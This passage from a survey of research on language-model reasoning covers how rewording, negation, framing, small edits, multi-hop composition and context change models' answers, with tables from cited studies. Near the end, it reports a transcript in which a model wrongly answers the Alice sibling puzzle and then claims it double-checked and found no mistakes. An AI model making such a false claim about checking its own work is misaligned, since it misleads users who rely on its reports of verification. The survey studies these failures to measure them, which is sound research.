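They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B on puzzles that mixed the three. The models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of the puzzles, about 20 points more than when they answered the original puzzles twice. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Explaining the equivalences in the prompt barely helped. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed puzzles rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%.

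The rewritten puzzles may be harder, since "Carlos is not good at soccer, or he joins the club" is harder to understand than the original rule. Liu and colleagues therefore compared two rewritten sets with each other. Qwen's answers differed on 19.2% of the puzzles, compared with 2.6% between repeated runs. For o3, 12.5% of answers changed from right to wrong between two such sets, and 10.8% changed from wrong to right. They argue that if difficulty were the main cause, most changes would be from right to wrong.

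That comparison is incomplete because the repeat-run figure comes from the original puzzles. A model that struggles with the rewritten puzzles may guess more often on them, and guesses vary from run to run. The English word "or" is also ambiguous, and a reader who takes it to mean "one but not both" will draw conclusions that the logical formula does not allow.

Training can reduce the inconsistency. Liu and colleagues converted each puzzle into a decision diagram, a graph that checks the basic facts in a fixed order and branches on each one until it reaches true or false. Equivalent rules yield the same diagram. They trained a small network to turn diagrams into vectors and fed the vectors into some layers of Llama 3.1 8B. With one training method, the share of answers that changed on the mixed puzzles fell from 30.6% to 13.9%, but accuracy on those puzzles rose only from 61.8% to 64.2%.

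### Changing the question around a statement

A tester can also leave the premises as they are and change how the question introduces the conclusion. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* for inferences with "must", "probably" and "might". For instance, if Savir will probably be at the party, it follows that he might be there, but not that he certainly will be. Their 14,320 prompts covered ten valid patterns of inference and three invalid ones. The table shows the combined accuracy of all 29 models on five forms of question and their negations.

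| Positive question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that …? | 71.0% | Is it false that …? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that …? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that …? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that …? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that …? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that …? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that …? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that …? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that …? | 29.2% |

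Accuracy on the positive forms varies by less than four points, so the choice between "true", "correct" and "valid" makes little difference. Negation lowers accuracy by 13 to 19 points in four of the forms and by about 38 points in the last.

An accuracy of 29% on yes–no questions is well below guessing, which suggests that many models were answering a different question from the one Hasan and colleagues had in mind. English speakers often use "Does it not follow that …?" to invite agreement, and a yes then means that it does follow. Hasan and colleagues recognise this ambiguity and measured its effect by comparing questions that used "incorrect" and "invalid" with questions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% with the prefixes and 17.5% with "not", and its share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. Scoring the "not" questions as requests for agreement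 raises Sonnet's accuracy on them to 82.5%, slightly above its score with the prefixes. For this model at least, the drop is therefore better evidence of an ambiguity in English than of a failure of logic.

The ambiguity also affects the main measure, the competence floor, which is the lower of a model's accuracies on questions where yes is correct and questions where no is correct. A model that always says yes scores 0, and one that guesses scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675. On positive questions alone, however, Gemma 4 31B accepted 97.7% of the valid inferences and rejected 98.0% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.7, with a floor of 0.570, accepted 89.2% and rejected 87.0%.

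The weak models mostly favour one answer, which is yes for some and no for others. Qwen3 0.6B accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97% of the invalid ones. Only 10 of the 29 models score above 0.5 on the positive questions.

Content also affects whether models judge an inference correctly, though some of these errors are again excusable. It is invalid to infer "probably both" from "probably A" and "probably B", because two events can each be likely without being likely together. Qwen3 14B rejected this inference every time when the premises were about two people being at the same party, but only 4% of the time when they were about one person attending an event and giving a presentation. People who give a presentation at an event also attend it, so a sensible reader might accept "probably both" in that case.

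Hasan and colleagues switched off reasoning wherever they could and read only the first word of the open models' answers, so their results describe immediate replies. Asking for numbers may also give a more favourable picture than asking for yes or no. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills asked GPT-5 for numerical probabilities and judged them coherent, including on whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one. The closest model to GPT-5 that Hasan and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini, had a floor of 0.455.

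### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also fail a converse question because it never learned the fact in that direction. Berglund, Tong and colleagues called this the reversal curse in 2023. For example, a model trained on their invented statement that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey through Time" may be able to name the film when given the director, but not the director when given the film.

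*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) specifies that a model trained on a fact A R B, where R is a relation, should be able to predict A from B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. The inverse of "directed" is "was directed by". Swapping the two names alone does not always produce an equivalent statement. "Rome is a city" does not mean that a city is Rome, so it is correct for a model not to reverse it.

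The usual explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token practises predicting the film from the director, because the film comes later in the sentence, but gets no practice at the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model that stores its facts in one matrix. One block of the matrix links the first item to the second, and another links the second to the first. Training only on forward facts fills the first block and leaves the second at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

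Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested what makes the reversal curse disappear. They trained models on many facts stated in both directions, which gave the models a chance to learn that the relations were reversible, but included the test facts only in the forward direction. Ordinary next-token training still produced close to 0% accuracy on the reversed test questions.

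Two methods that hide words during training did better. In masked language modelling, the model fills in blanks using the words on both sides. The other method keeps next-token prediction but shows the model a passage with blanks, followed by the full passage. Masked language modelling reached 86.4% accuracy on facts about fictional celebrities and 60.2% on comparisons between nonsense words, while the other method reached 45.0% and 16.7%. Accuracy fell to zero when Coda-Forno and colleagues left the first item visible in every example, so the model needed practice at predicting that item.

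Although the answers improved, Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the networks probably stored a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. In both kinds of network, the internal state for a reversed fact remained far from the state for the original. A simple classifier also could not reliably tell whether a step between states led from a fact to its reverse or to some other stored fact. However, their test would miss a more complicated link between the two entries.

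The reversal curse affects facts stored in a model's weights. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that models use information in the prompt much more flexibly, so a model that cannot recall who directed a film may still answer correctly when the prompt contains the forward sentence. A wrong answer to a reversed factual question is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot reason about converses.

### Moral dilemmas and the word "no"

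Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, but a tester can still check whether a model's answers are consistent. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The tester can ask the model whether to leave the meeting to help, and separately whether to stay in the meeting rather than help. A model that answers no to both has ruled out both options, and its probabilities of answering yes sum to 0 instead of 1.

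In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1), then tested rewritten dilemmas on another 474 people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, leaned towards answering no. Both tendencies reappeared in everyday conflicts taken from a Reddit forum.

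Chatbot training may be partly responsible. The chat version of Llama 3.1 showed both biases, but the base model and Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments, did not.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of 218 dilemmas, each in two frames. In one dilemma, a deer is suffering after a driver hit it, and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is standing by. In the action frame, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether you will tell the friend to euthanise the deer. In the omission frame, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who wants the deer put down should answer yes and then no, and someone who doesn't should answer the reverse. Answering no to both questions favours inaction whatever happens to the deer, and answering yes to both favours action.

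| Model | No in both frames | Yes in both frames | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Random answers would be consistent half the time, so the two small models at the top did no better than chance. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B chose the same outcome in both frames for about 85% of the dilemmas, which is fairly stable for a set chosen to be divisive. To build the set, Lee and colleagues had a model answer each dilemma from five philosophical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and kept the dilemmas in which at least two viewpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models in their main test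 said no in both frames to 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with about 12% of a sample of the rejected dilemmas.

Lee and colleagues call answering "no" in both frames "omission bias", but "no" means inaction in both, so their design cannot separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no". They would also need questions in which "yes" means inaction, such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?"

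*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) argues that the lean towards one answer does not reflect a shift in moral judgement. It summarises the effect of a frame with a formula:

P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

One can read P as the probability of choosing an option and θ as the model's underlying preference for it. The frame shifts that preference up or down by m, s controls how sharply choices depend on preference, and the logistic function σ converts the result into a probability. If θ = 0.5, m = 1 and s = 1, the model chooses the option 82% of the time in one frame and 38% in the other. A tester who used only one frame could conclude that the model favours the option or that it opposes it, depending on the frame. Averaging the log-odds from both frames (1.5 and −0.5) cancels the frame's effect and leaves θ/s, which is 0.5 here.

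In this formula, a frame reverses the more frequent choice only when m is larger than the size of θ. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that divisive dilemmas produced more double noes, since a model's own preference is probably weaker in those dilemmas.

Labels can have a similar effect. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found models' responses highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld. Song and colleagues trace some order effects to the transformer architecture, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the model processes the second option in light of the first but not the first in light of the second.

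Writing out reasoning made the models more consistent on average, but not in every case. When Lee and colleagues asked their eight main models to think step by step, the share of consistent pairs rose from 63.7% to 71.7%. Double noes fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, but double yeses rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. For Llama 3.1 70B, which had been among the most consistent models, the share of consistent pairs fell from 84.4% to 74.8%.

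Another prompt instructed the models to give a tentative answer, imagine the same dilemma with the default reversed, and answer again. This closely resembles the test's own comparison, but consistency fell to 42.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that answers "no" at the first step may use the rest of its reasoning to justify that answer.

### Small edits that change the answer

A model that ignores small changes will do well on rewordings that keep the correct answer the same and badly on those that change it. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) edited single statements in logic problems, for example by changing "or" to "and" or "to the right of" to "to the left of", and used a solver to determine whether the correct answer had changed.

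On FOLIO, a set of reasoning problems written by experts, Gemma 3 27B scored 3.6 points higher after edits that left the answer the same and 23.3 points lower after edits that changed it. It gave the old answer to 27.5% of the problems whose answer had changed, and Llama 3 8B did so for 42.0%. These figures don't measure memorisation directly, because FOLIO problems have only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that reasons incorrectly will often give the old answer even if it hasn't memorised it. On puzzles about the order of objects, Gemma 3 27B repeated the old answer in 13.1% of cases and Qwen3 4B in only 3.4%.

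Even the edits that preserved the answer changed the premises rather than reframing them. "The blue book is to the left of the yellow book" contradicts the original clue, and the answer stays the same only because it does not depend on that clue. Thatikonda and colleagues found that average accuracy hid many of the changes on individual problems. After one edit, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on FOLIO went from 81.2% to 82.1%, but its answers to 16.2% of the edited problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of this may be run-to-run variation, for which they allowed a flat 5%.

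Programming problems can also show whether a model is repeating an old answer. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed a decisive word, such as "max" to "min", in 50 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. They ran the programs written for the changed problems against the tests for the original problems, and 46% passed. A program that passed had probably solved the original problem instead of the changed one.

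Ismailov and Asanova count the other 54% as adapted, which is probably too generous. A program can fail the old tests because it is wrong for both versions of the problem, and the models failed roughly 8 to 15% of the unedited problems. But repeating the old program was sometimes reasonable, because the prompt still contained the original function name, and a name like "maxProfit" contradicts a request for the minimum. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the names with a neutral word, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell to 34%.

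They also deleted words from the problems step by step. With the function name left in place, 85% of the programs still passed even when most of the text was gone. A description missing most of its words may no longer determine the task, so this pass rate may not show robustness. The models had probably seen these well-known problems in training and recognised them from the name and a few remaining words. Replacing the name lowered the pass rate to 65%. Reasoning versions of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, were no more likely than the standard versions to adapt when a decisive word changed.

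A test of robustness therefore needs both kinds of variant. Let M(x) again be the model's answer to x, and let c(x) be the correct answer. If T is a harmless change and U is a small edit that changes the correct answer, a model that has the capability should satisfy

M(T(x)) = c(T(x)) = c(x)

M(U(x)) = c(U(x)) ≠ c(x)

Two useless models could both answer the original yes–no questions correctly. One repeats its original answer to every variant, so it gets all the harmless variants right and all the answer-changing edits wrong. The other reverses its answer whenever it detects a change, so it gets the harmless variants wrong and the answer-changing edits right. A test with only one kind of variant would give one of these models a perfect score, and a test that averaged the accuracies on the two kinds would give each model 50%. Taking the lower of the two accuracies, as Hasan and colleagues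 do for questions answered yes and questions answered no, gives both models zero.

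## When a model can do each part but not the whole

Changing the numbers in a word problem changes the answer but not the method, so a model that can apply the method should get the right answer for any small numbers. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a puzzle they call Alice in Wonderland. In one version, Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. He has those 6 sisters plus Alice, so the answer is 7. If Alice has N brothers and M sisters, the answer is M + 1.

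Nezhurina and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, four versions of the puzzle 60 times each. It was right almost every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, but almost never when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. The gap remained whether the prompt asked for careful thought or for the answer alone. GPT-4's average across the versions, 48%, obscures this gap. Accuracy fluctuated in the same way for Claude 3 Opus (51% on average) and GPT-4o (59%). Most other models scored below 40%, and many scored close to zero.

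Sixty runs are enough to show how GPT-4 does on one version, but four versions are a small sample, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge. The two extreme versions differ both in their numbers and in whether the sisters or the brothers come first. Neither difference affects the method, so GPT-4 was responding to something irrelevant, but the test doesn't show what it was.

To find out whether the models lacked some basic skill, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the first sentence of the puzzle and changed the question:

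| Control question | Answer | Skill tested |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | following family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | choosing and doing the right sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | recognising that Alice is a girl and counting her |

Models that scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well on all three, with little difference between versions. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models have the basic skills but fail to detect the structure that the versions share.

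The question about girls is the best evidence for this, because it has the same answer as the original puzzle. The question about brothers is weaker evidence, because a model can answer it by repeating a number from the text, which gives the wrong answer to the original. None of the three questions tests whether a model counts Alice among her brother's sisters, although a fourth question could. The models may therefore have failed at that step rather than at combining the others.

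### Leaked puzzles and reasoning models

Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, solved nearly every version and also did well when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a version that was unpublished at the time, in which Bob is Alice's brother. He has 6 brothers and she has 3 sisters. The question is how many brothers Alice has, and the answer is again 7.

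Nezhurina and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle to see whether leaked puzzles could produce this pattern. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but stayed low on the puzzle with both siblings. Leaked examples could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment cannot show that they did.

They tested reasoning models on newer puzzles to reduce this risk. One replaces the siblings with male and female friends, and states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The largest conventional models averaged below 20% on the newer puzzles. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, solved 59% of the friends puzzles, but its accuracy varied widely depending on the numbers used. It had solved 80% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition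 for school students. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's reasoning, solved 73% of the AIME problems but only 0.3% of the friends puzzles. It probably misread the puzzles in a consistent way, since guessing among small numbers would produce a higher score.

OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70% on the newer puzzles, and their scores fluctuated much less. On a harder puzzle about two circles of colleagues, o1-preview's scores still ranged from below 60% to above 80% when only one number changed. The study includes no models from 2026. A new model's success on the original puzzle would be hard to interpret because the puzzle and its answers have been public for more than two years.

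### The compositionality gap

Two-hop questions make it easier to test every part. For the ancient monument Taq-i Kisra, a tester can ask a model for its country (Iraq), then for the capital of Iraq (Baghdad), and then for the capital of the country where the monument stands. Press and colleagues, who tested GPT-3 on such questions in 2022, called the shortfall on the combined question the compositionality gap. In the notation g(f(x)), with z = f(x), it can be written as

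gap = 1 − P(g(f(x)) is right | f(x) and g(z) are both right)

If a model gets both parts right for 100 monuments and the combined question right for 60 of them, the gap is 40%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on 18 kinds of task, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year, or adding 100 to a number and then doubling it. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input. Llama 3 3B failed the combined task on 20% to 100% of the items whose parts it got right, depending on the task.

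Larger models did better, up to a point. On four of the tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, but the chat version of the largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also reduced the gap, from 49% for GPT-4o to 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, and from 41% for DeepSeek-V3 to 31% for DeepSeek-R1.

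Part of the gap may arise because models misunderstand the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick left instructions out of their main prompts to avoid nudging the models towards working in two steps, so the models had to infer the task from ten examples. A model that sees book titles paired with years might assume they are publication years. The gap also depends on what the model has to compose. These tests mostly used facts stored in the model's weights, whereas other tests put the facts in the prompt.

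Models trained at a modest scale struggle to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them seven short sentences. Three stated someone's birth year, three stated that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, and the last asked for a birth year that could be found only by combining a sentence of each kind. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. Changing the wording and answer format did not help.

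*Think Fast* (2026) found that the best commercial models could reliably track data over five or six hops without written reasoning. A two-hop failure in a small research model is therefore a poor guide to what current commercial models can do, though it can still help explain how such failures arise.

### Two routes to the same answer

A model may answer the combined question correctly without composing the steps. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream after an earlier layer. This shows which tokens the model would be most likely to output if it stopped there.

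When Llama 3 3B had to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable trace of the director's name. The model can answer correctly with or without a detectable intermediate answer, and which of these a task showed was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22). In 82% of individual items, the signal for the intermediate answer was either very weak or strong, rather than in between.

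The best predictor of the route was the geometry of the model's vectors. Let e(x) be the vector the model assigns to the input, and u(y) the vector in its final matrix for the first token of the answer. For some tasks, a single shift t takes nearly every input to its answer:

u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated t from 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest. The trace of an intermediate answer was weaker where the shift worked better. The r² was 0.65 for Llama 3 3B, and the average over the models they tested was similar. They suggest that a model answers directly when it has learned a good representation of the whole relation, and composes otherwise.

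The correlation for Llama 3 3B rests on only twelve tasks, because the model solved too few items in the other six. Two of the twelve ask for a birth year, and many birth years begin with the same token, so a single shift could fit those two fairly well even if the model had learned little about individual films or books. The logit lens can also miss information stored in a form that the final matrix does not decode. However, Khandelwal and Pavlick reached similar conclusions with a second decoding method and by altering the intermediate vectors.

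A model can go directly from a film to its director's birth year if it has effectively memorised the answer, but this doesn't help with a new combination of facts.

### When small errors add up

Long tasks offer a simpler explanation for failure, which is that small errors accumulate. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, 50 steps all succeed only 36% of the time:

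0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

To finish 50 steps 90% of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99.8% of the time. On this view, a model can have every skill a task requires and still usually fail, even if it has no special difficulty combining them.

The calculation assumes that an error is permanent. A model that writes out its work can go back and correct it. If it makes an error in 2% of steps and repairs a share c of these errors, the chance of finishing with every step right becomes

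(1 − 0.02(1 − c))ⁿ

With c = 0.8, the chance of success over 50 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Whether a step ends up correct now depends on what the model does at later steps, so multiplying the original success rates no longer gives the right answer.

Errors can also cluster in particular problems. Suppose a model fails every step in 2% of problems and no steps in the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but it solves 98% of the problems, however long they are. Models made clustered errors on the Alice puzzle. On the versions that models usually failed, Nezhurina and colleagues found the most common answers were wrong, so a vote among many attempts would not have helped.

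Another test is to ask a model to add two numbers and write the total in words, which takes more steps as the numbers get longer. Colin Frasier tried this with GPT-4o. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reproduced Frasier's results, then repeated the experiment with Qwen3.8 27B, a 2026 model, with reasoning switched off. Each figure below is the percentage correct out of 30 sums in which both numbers had the stated length.

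| Digits in each number | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 73 | 97 | 23 | 13 | 97 | 0 | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 93 | 53 | 47 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen's accuracy falls roughly as expected if errors accumulate, but GPT-4o's depends more on how the numbers are split up than on how many steps the sum takes. GPT-4o is far better at adding nine-digit numbers than seven-digit ones, and its accuracy peaks at six, nine and twelve digits. English number words group digits in threes, as thousands, millions and billions, and GPT-4o's tokenizer also splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. The two groupings match only when the number of digits is a multiple of three, which is probably why those sums are easier.

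With reasoning switched on, Qwen correctly added 167 of 169 pairs of numbers, one pair for each combination of lengths from 1 to 13 digits. Without reasoning, it had scored 23.6% over the same combinations of lengths. In at least one of the longer sums, it stopped, wrote that it would redo the work more carefully, and lined up the digits again. It also wrote down each column and carry, so the improvement may come more from working in small steps than from catching mistakes.

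Asking a model to check its reasoning does not always work, either. In a transcript that Song and colleagues reproduce, a model is told that Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother and is asked to double-check its reasoning. It answers that the brother has 4 sisters, when he has 5 including Alice, and adds that it has double-checked and found no mistakes.

Accumulating errors cannot explain the main results on the Alice puzzle, because every version takes the same steps. In puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, testers increase the difficulty by adding moves. Accumulating errors also explain little of the compositionality gap. A model that was 95% reliable on each of two facts would fail to combine them about 10% of the time, but most of the gaps Khandelwal and Pavlick found were several times larger.

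### Familiar pieces and the coverage principle

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues proposed that transformers solve multi-step problems by matching parts of each problem to pieces seen in training. On tasks such as multi-digit multiplication and logic puzzles, they found that models' accuracy collapsed as the number of steps grew. Matching can make a model seem able to multiply. The last digit of 27 × 34 depends only on the 7 and the 4, so a model that has seen many products of numbers ending in 7 and 4 can get that digit right without working out the rest. Longer problems have more pieces, and a model is less likely to have seen them together.

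Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turned this idea into a prediction about which inputs a pattern-matching model can handle. They considered tasks of the form

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

For example, x₁ might be a landmark, x₂ the relation "country of", and x₃ a second relation such as "capital of". Suppose the training data give Rome as the capital of the country for both the Colosseum and the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The fragments "Colosseum, country of" and "Leaning Tower, country of" then have the same answer in the same context, "capital of". If the data also give the national anthem of the Colosseum's country, a learner can swap one landmark for the other and infer the anthem of the Leaning Tower's country.

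Two input fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in all of them. A dataset's coverage is its own inputs plus every input you can reach from them by swapping equivalent fragments one or more times. Under the coverage principle, a learner that relies only on these equivalences has no basis for its answers outside the coverage.

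To test it, Chang and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks in which f₁ and f₂ were random tables, so the models had no other regularity to exploit. Within the coverage, the models learned inputs with more shared contexts much sooner. The data needed grew at least as fast as the square of the number of symbols, so doubling the symbols required at least four times as many examples. Making the model 20 times larger did not reduce the amount of data needed.

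Outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at 2%, which is chance level with 50 symbols. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those test items relied on at least one entry of a random table that had never been used in training, and no learner could have worked out what it was. The relation between the number of shared contexts and the speed of learning is better evidence that these models learn through equivalences.

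Chang and colleagues also allow for two ways of generalising that do not depend on coverage. A model can use a property of an operation, such as working out 3 + 5 from 5 + 3, or it can apply one stored operation at several points in a problem. The principle therefore limits a particular way of learning, and a model that reuses its operations could generalise beyond that limit.

### Why the second fact is harder

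A fairer test of composition teaches the model every fact and withholds only some combinations of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, did this with 2,000 invented entities and 40,000 facts linking them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. In the table, "practised" facts are those in the 95%.

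| First fact | Second fact | Standard transformer | Looped transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | perfect | 100% |
| not practised | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | not practised | near chance | 97% |
| not practised | not practised | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use a fact it had never used in a two-hop question for the first hop, but not for the second. Zhang and colleagues trace this to which layers look up each fact. To answer a two-hop question, the lower layers find the entity that links the two facts, and the upper layers then look up the second fact. But when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers already find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact.

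Two experiments support this account. Zhang and colleagues used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They replaced the vector for the linking entity with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training the model usually still gave the right answer, so the first lookup was producing a vector that the upper layers could use. In the second experiment, they found that a simple linear formula could predict the final vector from the layer 5 vector when the model recalled single facts, but worked much less well for two-hop questions. That is the expected result if the upper layers mostly pass on single facts but do further computation for two-hop questions.

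The looped transformer runs the same four layers twice, so it can look up anything on the second pass that it can look up on the first. This resembles the reuse of a stored operation that Chang and colleagues describe. The looped models did less well on natural-language facts from Wikidata, scoring 74% to 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 62% to 66% when both were. In *DiscoLoop* (2026), another looped transformer remained far from perfect on unpractised facts, but adjusting the vectors at the position of the linking entity nearly closed the gap without further training. The model already had both facts, so the remaining errors apparently came from the form of the intermediate answer.

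Fixing this failure may not require a different architecture. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) kept a standard GPT-2-like model but changed the format of its training data so that single facts appeared at the position where the model performs the second lookup. The model then combined facts it had never seen combined, which closed the gap in their test. This suggests that the failure comes from how a model learns its facts.

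These models are small and were trained on invented facts, whereas a commercial model's training data will include many of its facts in a wide range of sentences. But the account fits the smaller gaps of reasoning models, because when they write out the linking entity as text, it enters the model again at the bottom layer.

### Counting hops in medical records

*Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) examined the effect of extra steps, or hops, in practical work, using 301 questions that clinicians had written about patients' records. A one-hop question asks for a single fact, such as the patient's allergies. A three-hop question might ask whether the patient is eligible for extra breast cancer screening under current guidelines. A four-hop question combines material from at least four places, such as when summarizing all specialist consultations. The table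 shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the clinician's, as judged by a language model.

| Model | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.6 | 28.3 | 21.4 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended thinking | 34.2 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 26.1 | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.8 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 23.5 |

Accuracy fell as the number of hops rose, and the trend was statistically significant for every model. Basu connects it to a theorem by Peng and colleagues (2024), which states that a single attention layer cannot reliably compose two functions over n items if

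H(d + 1)p < n log n

Here H is the number of heads, d the length of each vector and p the number of bits per value. With 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16 bits, the left side is 147,648, so the limit takes effect at about 11,000 items. But the theorem covers only one layer, and deployed models have dozens, which can handle successive steps. Basu therefore treats the theorem as motivation for the study, not as a derivation of the results.

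The low scores on one-hop questions suggest that something other than composition caused most of the errors. Basu cut each record to its first 8,000 characters, and the most common error was failing to give an answer. Without extended thinking, Claude gave no answer to 52% of one-hop questions and 73% of four-hop questions. Declining to answer is reasonable if the model does not have the relevant part of the record.

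Basu checked whether cutting the records short had hurt performance more on questions with more hops. A comparison of words suggested that it had not, and performance still fell from 30.6% at one hop to 14.7% at four when Basu allowed 32,000 characters. But matching words cannot establish that a record contains everything needed for a four-part summary, and a summary can differ from the clinician's answer in more ways than a list of allergies can. Basu also did not ask for the component facts of each question separately, so the study shows that questions with more hops are harder, but not that the models knew the parts.

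Independent errors at each hop don't explain the figures either. If each hop succeeded 30.6% of the time, Claude would get two-hop questions right 9% of the time and four-hop questions less than 1% of the time, far below the rates Basu observed. Missing information could account for much of the difference, because it would make some questions unanswerable regardless of the number of hops and leave others unaffected.

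Extended thinking did not significantly reduce the decline, but this was a weak test of reasoning. The prompt asked Claude to answer concisely, and Claude used an average of only 70 to 136 of the 3,000 thinking tokens allowed. With a limit of 16,000, the average was still only 83 to 190. OpenAI's o4-mini, set to high reasoning effort, also became less accurate as the number of hops rose.

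## The same task in a changed context

A model's answer can also depend on what surrounds a task. Let x be the task and c everything else the model has to process, such as other text or earlier messages. A model whose ability does not depend on context should satisfy

M(c, x) = M(c′, x)

for any contexts c and c′ that leave the correct answer the same. Unlike rewording, putting "44 + 22 =" after ten pages of a lease leaves the task's own tokens and their initial vectors unchanged. Any change in the answer must then come from the task's later position, or from information that attention heads carry over from the lease.

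Few experiments are that clean. Researchers have also encoded tasks, split them across several messages and inserted errors into a model's own reasoning. These changes can add work or remove something the model needs, and then the task is no longer quite the same.

### Encoded mathematics problems

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, transformed problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways:

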